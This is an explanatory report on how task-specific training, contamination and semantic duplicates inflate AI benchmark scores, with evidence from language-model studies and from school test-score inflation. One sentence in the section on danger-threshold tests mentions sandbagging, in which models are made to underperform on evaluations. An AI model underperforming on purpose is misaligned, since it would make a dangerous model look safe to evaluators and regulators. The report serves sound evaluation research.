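# Disclosing and discounting task-specific training in high-stakes AI evaluations

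## What task-specific training is and why it changes the meaning of a score

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) models. It consists of a fixed set of problems, a rule for marking the answers and, usually, a public table that ranks models by score. Task-specific training is any training that uses knowledge of the task later used to evaluate the model. It tends to raise the score. The higher score can be accurate and still mislead, much as a learner driver who has practised only the examiner's route can pass the test and drive badly elsewhere. Readers could allow for this training if they knew about it, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop most advanced models.

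### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of a benchmark: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard. In MNIST, a classic benchmark from 1998, the problem is to identify the handwritten digit in a small grayscale image. The metric is the share of correct answers, and the best methods now reach about 99.87%.

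Many datasets are divided into three splits. Developers fit the model to the training split. They use the validation split to compare versions of the model and to tune settings such as the size of the network. They keep the test split out of both steps so that the score on it can estimate performance on problems that are new to the model. Test items that the developer cannot see at all form a held-out set.

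Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for inferring from "scored 80% on these items" that a model "would score about 80% on fresh items of the same kind". The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. They must be drawn independently from a single population of problems, and there must be enough of them. These conditions still allow a model to be prepared for the test. Under the old arrangement, everyone prepared on the same published training split, and the test showed whose method had used it best.

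A single language model is now evaluated on hundreds of different tests, and its training data includes a large part of the internet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that, as a result, evaluators neither know nor control what the model was trained on before they test it.

Developers train AI models in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the model and adjusts its weights, the strengths of the connections inside the network, until it predicts such material well. Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which makes similar answers more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a general model trained further on radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model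 attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. Many benchmarks also use automatic checks, so a problem written in the style of a benchmark can serve as a reinforcement-learning exercise with little extra work.

### Forms of exposure, from nearest the test to farthest

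The most direct form of task-specific training is training on the test items themselves. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software problems from public code repositories, and developers used it as a standard measure of coding ability for about eighteen months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over as many as 15 turns per problem. For some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's model needed only a task's identification number. This can happen without cheating, because developers routinely train on those repositories. If a model would solve 60% of unseen items, but a fifth of the test has leaked and the model answers all of that fifth correctly, its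 score rises to 68%.

A semantic duplicate is a training example equivalent in content to a test item but worded differently. For example, item 297 of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, requires a function that flattens a list containing other lists. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, and found a function that does the same job using a different method and different variable names. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP. Filters that look for matching strings of words catch few of these duplicates, and the best single method they tried removed only 6.5% of the ones they had confirmed. Flattening a list is also a common exercise, so any collection of Python code will contain it many times, even if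 nobody meant to include test items.

Developers can also train on a benchmark's own published training split. François Chollet released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI, with 400 training tasks and 600 evaluation tasks, 200 of them private. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) intended the training tasks as development material and a mock exam, so a developer who trains on them, as OpenAI did with its o3 model, is using them as intended.

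A developer who wants more practice material than the split provides can use similar tasks. MetaMathQA and Orca-Math together supply about 600,000 mathematics problems suitable as practice for GSM8K, a benchmark of multistep mathematical reasoning. Sometimes producing similar tasks takes almost no effort. The video-game benchmark CoinRun came with the program that generates its levels, so anyone could generate as many practice levels as they liked, as Chollet pointed out. A developer can also buy tasks from contractors, and outsiders may never see those tasks.

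Practice with the answer format is even further removed from training on the test itself, since the content need not overlap with the test at all. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its pre-training data to look more like question answering. Training on such data gives a model practice with the form of the test, regardless of how much it has learned about the subject. Format alone can affect scores. On the sentence-completion benchmark HellaSwag, newer models showed an advantage over older ones only after researchers recast the items as multiple-choice questions.

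The most indirect form of task-specific training leaves no test-like text in the training data. A developer trains several trial models on different mixtures of data, tests each on a benchmark, and keeps the mixture that scores highest. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 through extensive trials of this kind. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every method of selecting data has a target, which researchers often set implicitly by repeatedly training, testing and adjusting. The paper makes the target explicit by ranking pre-training documents on their similarity to a benchmark's training examples.

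Everyone agrees that test items do not belong in training data and that putting them there on purpose is malpractice. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, label deliberate fine-tuning on the test split "cheating". They define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about the right answer to at least one test item. Paraphrased items therefore count, while the training split and related datasets do not. Researchers disagree about some cases in between. For example, Palavalli and colleagues do not object to training on the test questions without their answers, but others call that contamination too. Semantic duplicates of test items spoil the score as leaked items do, but their presence is weak evidence of bad faith.

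Training on a benchmark's training split, or on data less closely related to the test, is generally legitimate. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) coined the phrase "training on the test task" for practices that bring knowledge of a test into training without using its test data. They treat such training as acceptable or at least unavoidable. It would be odd to forbid a company to teach its model mathematics because a mathematics benchmark exists. But honest practices can also affect the score. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, an early language model, Palavalli and colleagues found that related data often helped as much as the test data itself. A developer can therefore follow the rules and still publish a score that most readers will misunderstand, so the remedy has to be disclosure and adjustment more than prohibition.

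### Four claims that a score may support

Whether task-specific training matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) states that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a score, not to a benchmark in isolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M supports the inference I only together with further assumptions A. Task-specific training doesn't change M, but it undermines A, and each claim below depends on a different A.

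The most modest claim is that the model can do this task after being trained for it. A hospital that wants software to sort one type of scan needs nothing more. Training on the published split, on imitations or on the answer format doesn't undermine this claim, because the claim already includes the training. Only contamination does, because the test items are then no longer independent of the model. Chollet fully accepts task performance as a measure when the task, as specified, is the system's whole purpose.

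A claim of general ability draws a much broader conclusion from the same score. "This model reasons well" extends the result from the benchmark to other tests of reasoning, and then to reasoning itself. Freiesleben and Zezulka call these steps extrapolation and conceptualisation. Among other things, they require that performance hold up across related problems and that the benchmark capture what is essential to the ability. Every form of exposure matters to this claim, including the choice of a data mix, because each can raise the score on one test without improving performance on related tests. The result is score inflation, in which the score rises more than the skill the test should measure.

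Chollet's 2019 paper explains why inferring ability from skill fails so easily for machines. When a person plays chess at a high level, observers reasonably conclude that the person is intelligent, because no one is born knowing chess and the player must have used some general capacity to learn it. That conclusion depends on knowing how people acquire skills, and machines can acquire them differently. Chollet says developers can "buy" skill for a machine by building in the solution, as IBM did with the chess computer Deep Blue, or by supplying unlimited training data.

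Chollet's simplest illustration is a lookup table. A program stores an enormous number of game situations, each with a good move, and handles any new situation by finding the nearest stored one. With enough entries, it will play almost any video game well. Adding entries increases its skill but not its ability to generalise, which is fixed from the start by the matching rule. Chollet saw something similar in OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

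Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In outline, each task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the measure averages these contributions over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much each one matters. Priors are what the system has before training starts, and experience is what it takes in afterwards. Suppose that two models both score 80 and begin with priors worth 10 units, but one had 10 units of practice and the other 190. With difficulty held equal, the first gets 80 ÷ 20 = 4 and the second 80 ÷ 200 = 0.4. The real gap would be wider still, because generalisation difficulty itself shrinks as practice comes closer to the test. Chollet also wants this difficulty to be "developer-aware": a task counts as new only if the people who built the system had not seen it coming either. That covers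 the developer who never trains on anything like the benchmark but picks the data by watching the benchmark score.

The main practical objection is that the units in that example are invented. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) points to the difficulty of weighing built-in structure against experience when comparing two agents. Chollet concedes that fully measuring priors is impractical and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) raises a philosophical objection, doubting that the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency at acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet's judgement that deep-learning systems generalise only locally was about the systems of 2019 and is dated. The argument about measurement still holds despite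 these problems. An evaluator can ask for the denominator without ever computing the ratio, since a developer who reports a score without the training behind it has given only part of the numerator.

Task-specific training affects a comparison between two models only if it helps one more than the other. This helps explain why rankings held up so well on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark where models competed using common training data. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. Language models have no common training data to keep their rankings stable. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* likens comparing them to choosing between a worse student who came better prepared and a better student who came less prepared. Anyone who wants the better student has to equalize the preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo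 and colleagues do this with a procedure called train-before-test, which gives every model the same task-relevant training before scoring any of them. In their experiments, the apparent lead of newer models over older ones then disappeared.

When a test checks whether a model stays below a danger threshold, such as a certain level of skill at cyberattacks, the reassuring result is a low score rather than a high one. But a model that has never practised the task may fail because the task is unfamiliar, and someone else could later fine-tune it to supply the missing practice. A low score is therefore better evidence of safety if the model has had thorough task-specific training. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the effort to bring out the most a model can do. If training inflates the score on such a test, the likely error is a false alarm. Training that lowers the score is more damaging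 because it could make a dangerous model look safe. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that developers can make models underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging.

### What makes an evaluation high-stakes

An evaluation is high-stakes when an important decision, obligation or belief depends on its result, such as the release of a model, a legal duty, a purchase, or what the public believes about how fast AI is advancing. The stakes depend on how the result is used, so if a graduate student and a regulator run the same benchmark, only the regulator's run needs a full account of the training.

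The stakes of a score are clearest in release decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* states that evaluation results inform the company's decisions on deployment and safety, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks. The paper also shows that scores can be misleading for reasons other than training. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation after auditing SWE-Bench Pro and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

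Benchmarks help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. Eriksson and colleagues, who work at the European Commission's research centre, also expect benchmarks to play a large part in showing that high-risk systems meet the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An inflated score could therefore bring a developer obligations when a general-purpose model is classified, but help it show compliance when a high-risk system is assessed.

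Buyers need to know only whether a model suits their own uses, and sometimes they can find out without the benchmark. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* describes a firm that has both a developer's score on questions about supplied text and its own study of memos written with the model and then reviewed. The firm's study may justify using the model for one type of request, with review, and rule it out for another, without settling what the model can do in general. A buyer with no such study has to rely on the developer's score, so the training behind that score matters a great deal.

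Claims about progress reach the widest audience. Chief executives quote their companies' results on MMLU, a test of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, in shareholder presentations, and news of one developer's results on reasoning benchmarks has moved stock markets around the world. Investors' attention makes it worthwhile for a company to spend heavily on a single test. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing power to get its high score on ARC-AGI.

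## How much training on a benchmark's task raises the score

In experiments with language models that answer questions, training on a benchmark's task has raised scores by anywhere from zero to more than 20 percentage points. With agents, which are models that act over many steps in a simulated environment, it has raised scores by more than 70 points. Outsiders can rarely tell how many practice problems a model's training data contains, so some researchers compare models from before and after such training became common. Others train an existing model on the task themselves and measure how its score changes.

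An early study, Li and Flanigan's *Task Contamination* (2024), compared how models did on datasets released before and after developers collected the models' training data. It tested 12 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 16 classification datasets, for 192 pairings of model and dataset. Models were far more likely to do better than always giving the most common answer when the dataset came out before the training data was collected. The later datasets were not harder, since a baseline model fine-tuned on each dataset did about equally well on old and new ones. But other things that change over time could produce the same pattern, as Li and Flanigan acknowledge, and counting how often models beat the most common answer doesn't measure the size of the effect in points.

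### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this effect. They evaluated 56 base models (pre-trained but not post-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, mainly on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because around then developers' technical reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pre-training.

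A model's score also depends on how much computing power, or compute, went into training it. To compare newer and older models at equal compute, the team fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is the model's accuracy, the share of questions it gets right.
- C is the compute spent on pre-training, counted in arithmetic operations. The team estimated it as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.
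- c_e is the point on the logarithmic scale at which models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the term with max is zero.
- α is the slope, or how much accuracy rises with each further step in log C.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU's four-option questions.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

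Models with about the same training compute can differ greatly in size and amount of training data. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Llama 3 8B has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.2 × 10²³. In the equation, the two models differ almost only in date.

Newer models led by an estimated 7 points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 points on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). The researchers then trained every model on the same data for each benchmark and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and the 600,000 problems of MetaMathQA and Orca-Math for GSM8K. On both benchmarks the gap shrank to about half a point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones,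 as one would expect if the newer models had already trained for these tasks. Some older models rose from chance level to well above it.

Models with more compute still scored higher after this much practice, so it did not erase the real differences between models. The equation also fitted the scores better than before, accounting for 99% of the variation on MMLU instead of 94%. To check whether the fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models, the team tried five learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and let only the newer models use whichever gave them the best MMLU score. This moved the gap from half a point in favour of the older models to half a point in favour of the newer ones. Moving the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024 also made little difference.

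The practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56, and one moved by 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum was 16. Models released since November 2023 had raised the best score available at each level of compute, but after the adjustment this improvement was only about a fifth or a sixth as large.

### Recreating the gap

Newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the comparison so far doesn't prove that task-specific training caused the gap. To test whether it did, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models on the task-specific data for a single pass and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than those between the newer and older models, perhaps because every copy had received task-specific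 training and not every newer model had. Further task-specific training for both groups removed the difference.

A classifier that used only compute and score to tell older models from newer ones was right 74% of the time on GSM8K. After the older models were trained on the benchmark's task, its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The other check changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge contains school science questions, and HellaSwag, the sentence-completion benchmark, tests common sense. In the standard version of both, the model never sees a list of options. The evaluator calculates how probable the model finds each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Newer models had no significant lead on this version. When the team listed the options for the same questions, as MMLU does, and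 had the models pick one, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag.

Leaked test items are a poor explanation for this, because a model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both versions. When the change was reversed and the listed options were removed from MMLU, the newer models' lead almost disappeared. Much of that 7-point lead therefore seems to have been skill at multiple choice, although most readers take MMLU as a test of knowledge.

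Practice removed less of the newer models' lead on harder benchmarks. On MMLU Pro, which offers ten options instead of four, it cut the lead from 3.6 points to 2.4. On the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, it cut the lead from 1.6 points to 1.3. Both remaining gaps were statistically significant. The team suspects that the practice data was a poor match for MMLU Pro, since most of its questions had four options. When they removed six wrong options from each MMLU Pro question, the gap after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Their explanation is reasonable, but some of the remaining gap could be real improvement.

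The main results also don't rule out some real improvement. In a separate causal analysis, the team estimated that 0.0 points of the GSM8K gap came from something other than practice, but the standard error was 3.2 points, so a true gain of about 6 points would still be consistent with the data. The MMLU estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.9 points.

The most recent of these models dates from June 2024, and the largest of the newer ones has 20 billion parameters. The pattern also held for 36 post-trained models, where leads of 6.3 and 15.4 points shrank to within 0.1 and 2.7 points of zero. Still, the study doesn't justify subtracting 7 or 19 points from a current model's score. It shows that training on the task can raise scores by that much, and that a reader looking only at the scores would mistake the gain for progress.

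### Looking for duplicates in training data

The 56-model study inferred the practice from its effects, but Spiesberger and colleagues could look for it directly in Olmo 3's published data. They took a 1% random sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used a separate model to convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. For each benchmark problem, they retrieved the passages whose embeddings were closest to the problem's.

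Close matches aren't always duplicates, so a language model then checked up to 100 matches per problem from each training dataset, and a stronger model rechecked the ones it flagged. The team compared the first model's answers with their own labels on 190 pairs. The first model rarely flagged a pair that wasn't a duplicate. But among pairs from CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark, it missed about 30% of those in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. The counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

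The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the 468 CodeForces problems. In the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the team found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error. The team found no duplicates for MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that the solver has to reason through.

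The definition of a duplicate here is broad. A training example counts if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, and in 63% of the CodeForces duplicates the two problems shared only an algorithm. For example, one MBPP problem is about the numbers of zeros and ones in a string. Its "duplicate" is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, which the same method solves. Training on such an example can reasonably be called learning the method, so the high counts alone don't show that anyone's score is inflated.

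### Training on half a benchmark

To find out whether duplicates inflate scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on one half, using either exact copies of the problems or rewritten versions. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, produced most of the solutions. They then tested the fine-tuned model on the other half and on a related benchmark. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the ranges cover different ways of rewriting the problems.

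| Benchmark | Before training | Unseen half, after exact copies | Unseen half, after rewritten versions | Related benchmark, before and after rewritten versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.3 | 86.0–87.9 | True Detective: 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.4–36.8 | ARC Challenge: 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | HumanEval: 55.3, then 67.0 |

The clearest case is MuSR, where training on half of the mysteries raised accuracy on the unseen half from 66% to about 87%, as high as on the half used in training. The model had evidently learned how MuSR mysteries work, since memorising particular ones would have helped only with those it had seen. Training on the passages closest to MuSR that were not duplicates left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so similar subject matter was not enough to produce the gain.

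None of the gain carried over to True Detective, another set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The True Detective result is weak evidence, though, because the test might be too hard to detect a real improvement in reasoning. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it before any training, and guessing gives about 24%.

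The results differed on ZebraLogic, where exact copies raised accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points but rewritten puzzles did not help, and the most heavily rewritten ones lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. The team tentatively suggests that those puzzles differed too much from the originals. The "unseen" half may not have been entirely unseen, because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's data. ARC Challenge's science questions are also not very similar to logic puzzles.

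On MBPP, the gains did spread beyond the training problems. Training on rewritten problems raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the unseen half and by 11.7 on HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python exercises. The first gain is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance, while the second is a little over two. If the HumanEval gain is real, the model got better at writing short Python programs, and it would be wrong to subtract that improvement from its score as inflation. The shallow pattern is therefore clear on one of the three benchmarks, and whether training improves the underlying skill or only the score seems to depend on the benchmark.

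Those runs used large amounts of practice, so the team also tried a smaller amount. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP problem, and applied the same rate to MuSR. In a set of 10,000 ordinary training examples, they replaced 500 with rewritten mysteries, four for each of 125 originals. After ten passes through the data, models trained on this mixture scored higher on unseen mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples. The difference was 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

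The Olmo result is the least certain. The model trained on the mysteries had no lead after five passes, and about half of its later lead came from the other model getting worse. The amount of practice was also less realistic than it sounds. The rate comes from common Python exercises, whereas Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR, and the mysteries made up 5% of everything the models trained on. The experiment shows what a modest amount of practice can do, but not that such practice explains any released model's MuSR score.

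### What a held-out set misses

The usual remedy for leaked test items is a held-out set, but the Qwen3.5 results show that this detects only part of the gain from training. When the team trained that model on exact copies of the seen mysteries, it scored 100% on them and 75% on the unseen ones. An evaluator who had kept the unseen half private would have caught the 25 points that came from memorising. But the same model scored 63% on the unseen half when its training included no mysteries. The 12-point difference came from practice on mysteries of the same kind, and testing on fresh MuSR mysteries would not have revealed it, however many were used.

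The 75% score is a sound estimate of how the model would do on more MuSR mysteries. It misleads only readers who take it as a measure of general reasoning, and using a held-out set from the same source as the training material does not prevent that mistake.

The 56-model study supports this. A public leaderboard's curators had chosen MuSR and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, partly because they believed current models were not contaminated with them. MuSR was new, and access to GPQA's test questions was restricted. Newer models still led on both by about 1.5 points, and the lead disappeared once every model had been trained on multiple-choice questions. Keeping questions secret or replacing them often doesn't help when the advantage comes from familiarity with the type of question. To detect that, an evaluator needs a different test of the same skill, preferably one on which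 the model already scores well above chance, as Spiesberger and colleagues recommend.

They also raise an objection to their own project, which is that developers may no longer aim for models that cope with unfamiliar tasks and may prefer to train on every common task until little is unfamiliar. If that works, users may not care how shallow the generalisation is. The team accepts the point but replies that developers should then state openly that they no longer separate training from test. They add that filling in between known examples, even very well, may not amount to handling something new. The objection is fairly strong for a buyer with ordinary tasks, but much weaker for anyone using a benchmark to predict what a model will do in situations its developer did not foresee.

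### Reinforcement learning in benchmark-like environments

Training can be even closer to the test when the benchmark is for agents. These benchmarks are often simulated environments, such as a mock online shop, and a developer can use reinforcement learning to train an agent in the same environment later used to test it.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time and tested them in all five. The environments covered online shopping, answering questions with a search engine, household chores, crafting items in a game, and moving around a simple grid. The smaller model gained an average of about 51 points in the environment where it had trained and 3.3 points in the other four. The larger model gained about 41 and 3.4 points. The biggest single gain was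 78.6 points, for the smaller model on household chores.

Testing on new tasks in the same environment would not have revealed the difference. When the larger model trained only on the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. An evaluator who tested it on those harder, unseen tasks might well have concluded that it had become a much better agent in general.

Training in one environment sometimes lowered scores in another. The grid environment gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. After the larger model trained there, its shopping score fell from 28.6 to 10.3, apparently because the model had come to depend on the list. But training on search-engine questions, which involve searching as shopping does, raised the same model's shopping score by 18.5 points.

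Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found a less favourable balance in preliminary experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, where scores in unseen environments fell as scores in the training environment rose. Just 20 steps of reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate in the shopping environment from almost zero to 34.4%. They point out that "generalization" can mean doing well on eBay after training on Amazon, or doing well at mathematics after training on shopping. Much of the published evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is of the Amazon-to-eBay kind, so a developer's claim that a skill generalises means little unless the developer specifies what the model was tested on.

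It is also hard to predict where the gains will appear from a description of the training. Liu and colleagues tested agents in a simulated science laboratory. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, carried over to the laboratory better than training on household chores, even though the chores look much more like laboratory work. How the developer runs the training also matters. Adding irrelevant details to the training environment improved performance in other environments, and letting the model reason step by step helped preserve it.

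For agent benchmarks, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training from testing by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites, task types and difficulty levels. The results above support this advice, since a split by task alone would have missed most of the gap.

How these effects change in much larger models is uncertain. The reinforcement learning and duplicate experiments used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The 56-model study included models with up to 70 billion, but its largest model dates from 2023. Average gains in unfamiliar environments were similar for the two Qwen2.5 models, but the step from 3 to 7 billion parameters is too small to support a forecast. Spiesberger and colleagues did not examine the practice material that reinforcement learning environments generate, and they expect the much larger training sets of leading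 developers to contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's. Measuring the effect properly requires training two copies of a model, one with the practice and one without, which only the developer can do if the model's weights are private.

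## What school and admissions tests show about acceptable preparation

Education researchers, mostly in the United States, have studied test preparation since the early 1950s. They have measured how much it can raise scores beyond what pupils have learned, and have tried to agree on which kinds are acceptable. Pupils differ from language models in important ways, but inferring a skill from a score poses the same basic problem for both.

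### How a test stands for a wider skill

A test covers only a sample of what pupils are supposed to know. Popham (1991), in *Appropriateness of Teachers' Test-Preparation Practices*, explains that a pupil who answers 80% of the questions correctly should have mastered about 80% of the content domain, the knowledge or skill that the test represents. This inference holds only if the questions represent the domain fairly and the pupil's preparation did not favour those questions over the rest of the domain.

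In ASCD's *Teaching to the Test*, the knowledge being tested is a list of 500 vocabulary words. Suppose that a test asks for 25 of them. A pupil who knows 200 of the 500 words (40%) should get about 10 of the 25 right, also 40%. If the teacher then drills the class on the 25 test words, the pupil learns the 15 they didn't know and scores 100%, but knows only 215 words, or 43% of the list. The score has risen by 60 percentage points and knowledge of the list by only 3, so the other 57 points are score inflation.

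Few people care about the 25 words for their own sake. *Preparing Students To Take Standardized Achievement Tests* (Mehrens, 1989) gives the example of parents who want to know how well their child will do at another school next year. They need to know about the broader domain, and they can't learn much about it from a score if the child's lessons covered only the objectives on one test.

Score inflation also depends on what people stand to gain from a score. A publisher may show that its test agrees well with other measures of reading, and a state may then use the results to reward or punish schools. The publisher's evidence comes from pupils whose teachers had little reason to focus on the test. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, conclude that validity evidence gathered when the stakes are low is inadequate for using the same test to hold schools accountable.

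### Every state above average

Public concern about inflated scores in the US grew out of a survey by John Jacob Cannell, a physician who ran a small citizens' group in West Virginia. The state's third graders had scored at the 65th percentile on a national achievement test, although its college entrance scores were the third lowest in the country. Cannell wondered which state was below average if West Virginia was above it.

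Cannell (1987), in *Nationally Normed Elementary Achievement Testing in America's Public Schools*, describes writing to education officials in all 50 states. Thirty-two states tested elementary pupils statewide, and all 32 reported results above the national norm, apart from an occasional grade or subject. In the other 18 states, Cannell's group telephoned the largest school districts, and in each state most of these districts were above the norm. Of the 3,503 districts for which the group obtained results, 2,857 (82%) were above the norm.

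Every state could score above average because the publishers compared pupils with a "norm group" that had taken the test years earlier, so all the states could beat the norm if pupils had improved since then. Most of the publishers and officials whom Education Week (1987) interviewed gave this explanation and denied that the scores were inflated. Cannell replied that graduation rates and college entrance scores had fallen over the same period. He also found that states using three recently normed tests scored above average in the first year, and blamed this on inaccurate norms. If that is right, a high score could be misleading even where nobody had taught to the test.

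The trends are better evidence of teaching to the test. Every state that reused the same commercial test questions reported higher elementary scores that year. The three states that rotated their questions or tested a different sample of schools each year reported no improvement. When Washington, D.C., replaced a 17-year-old edition of its test with a newer one, its elementary scores fell by 20 percentile points. But a newer edition has newer norms, which may be harder to beat, and some states changed tests without any drop. Separating inflation from other causes required a more controlled comparison.

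### Giving pupils a test they had not prepared for

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, made such a comparison in a large, high-poverty urban district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test, "Test C", until 1986 and a similar one, "Test B", from 1987. In 1990, after teachers had spent four years preparing pupils for Test B, the researchers randomly chose third-grade classrooms and gave some of them Test C. Test C served as an audit test, a second measure of the same skill for which nobody has specifically prepared the pupils.

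The district reported scores in grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the typical score of a pupil in the seventh month of third grade. In mathematics, the median school scored 4.25 in 1986, the last year the district used Test C. The score fell to 3.7 when the district switched to Test B, then recovered to 4.3 by 1990. But on Test C, the median school scored 3.83 in 1990, about four months lower than in 1986. Adjusting for Test B's more recent norms lowers the 1990 Test C score to 3.7, six months below the Test B result. Much of the recovery therefore seems to have been specific to Test B.

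The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years lower. About 750 pupils took both tests, and their median mathematics score was at the 67th percentile on Test B and the 51st on Test C.

Pupils trying less hard on a test that didn't count is unlikely to explain the gap. To check this, the researchers gave other classrooms a parallel form of Test B, with the same design but different questions. This form didn't count either, yet scores on it were within one month or two percentile points of the official ones. Practice on the first test could still have hidden a small effect of lower effort.

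The same result suggests that memorised questions were not the main cause, since pupils did just as well on questions they had not seen. Their advantage was specific to this kind of test. If the researchers had checked the district's scores only with new Test B questions, they would have found almost nothing wrong, just as testing a model on new MuSR mysteries does not show whether it has practised on mysteries of the same kind.

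The team also wrote an alternate test that matched Test B's content but used other formats, including open-ended questions. Harder formats can lower scores, so the researchers first used pupils in two other districts to put both tests on a common scale. Even after this correction, pupils scored seven months lower on the alternate test in mathematics and three months lower in reading. Any audit needs this equating step, because otherwise a harder test could be mistaken for proof of inflation. Calculating a discount from an audit benchmark also starts with equating.

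The evidence for reading was mixed. The median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B in 1990, although its Test C score had fallen by four months since 1986. Changes in the pupil population don't explain the overall declines, since the schools' ethnic composition hardly changed on average.

*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, objects that the evidence is thin and that the 1991 study names neither the district nor the tests. It attributes inflated scores to lax test security rather than high stakes. The anonymity does prevent replication, and one grade in one district is limited evidence. But lax security alone doesn't explain this district's inflated scores well, because leaked questions would have helped much less on the parallel form. Koretz and colleagues had to promise anonymity to get any access, and one of their main sites still withdrew weeks before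 testing because of the political risk. Audits that need the audited organisation's consent may therefore never reach the worst cases.

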